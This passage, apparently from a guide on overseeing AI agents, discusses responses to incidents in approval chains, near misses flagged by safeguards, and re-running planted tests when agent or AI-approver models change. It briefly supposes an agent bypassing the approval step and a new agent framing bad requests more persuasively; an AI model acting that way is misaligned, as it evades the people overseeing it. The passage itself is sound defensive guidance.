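Adding an approver after an incident helps if the existing approvers missed something another person would probably have caught. If they all saw the same false description, the organisation needs a separate source of information. If the agent bypassed the approval step, the organisation needs to fix the agent's permissions. If the approvers caught the problem but the recall failed, it should test the recall procedure and use the lower recovery rate when it next calculates k.

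Near misses deserve the same attention. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends prioritising cases where a safeguard blocked the agent or a person refused an action. Five refused attempts to change the same supplier's bank details, for example, may reveal an attack before any money is lost.

The company should also repeat its planted tests whenever it replaces the agent's model or an AI approver's model. A new agent may make fewer bad requests but explain the remaining ones more persuasively, and a new approver may share more of the agent's mistakes. Until it has the results, the company can use either the old rule or the one it had planned for the new model, whichever is stricter.
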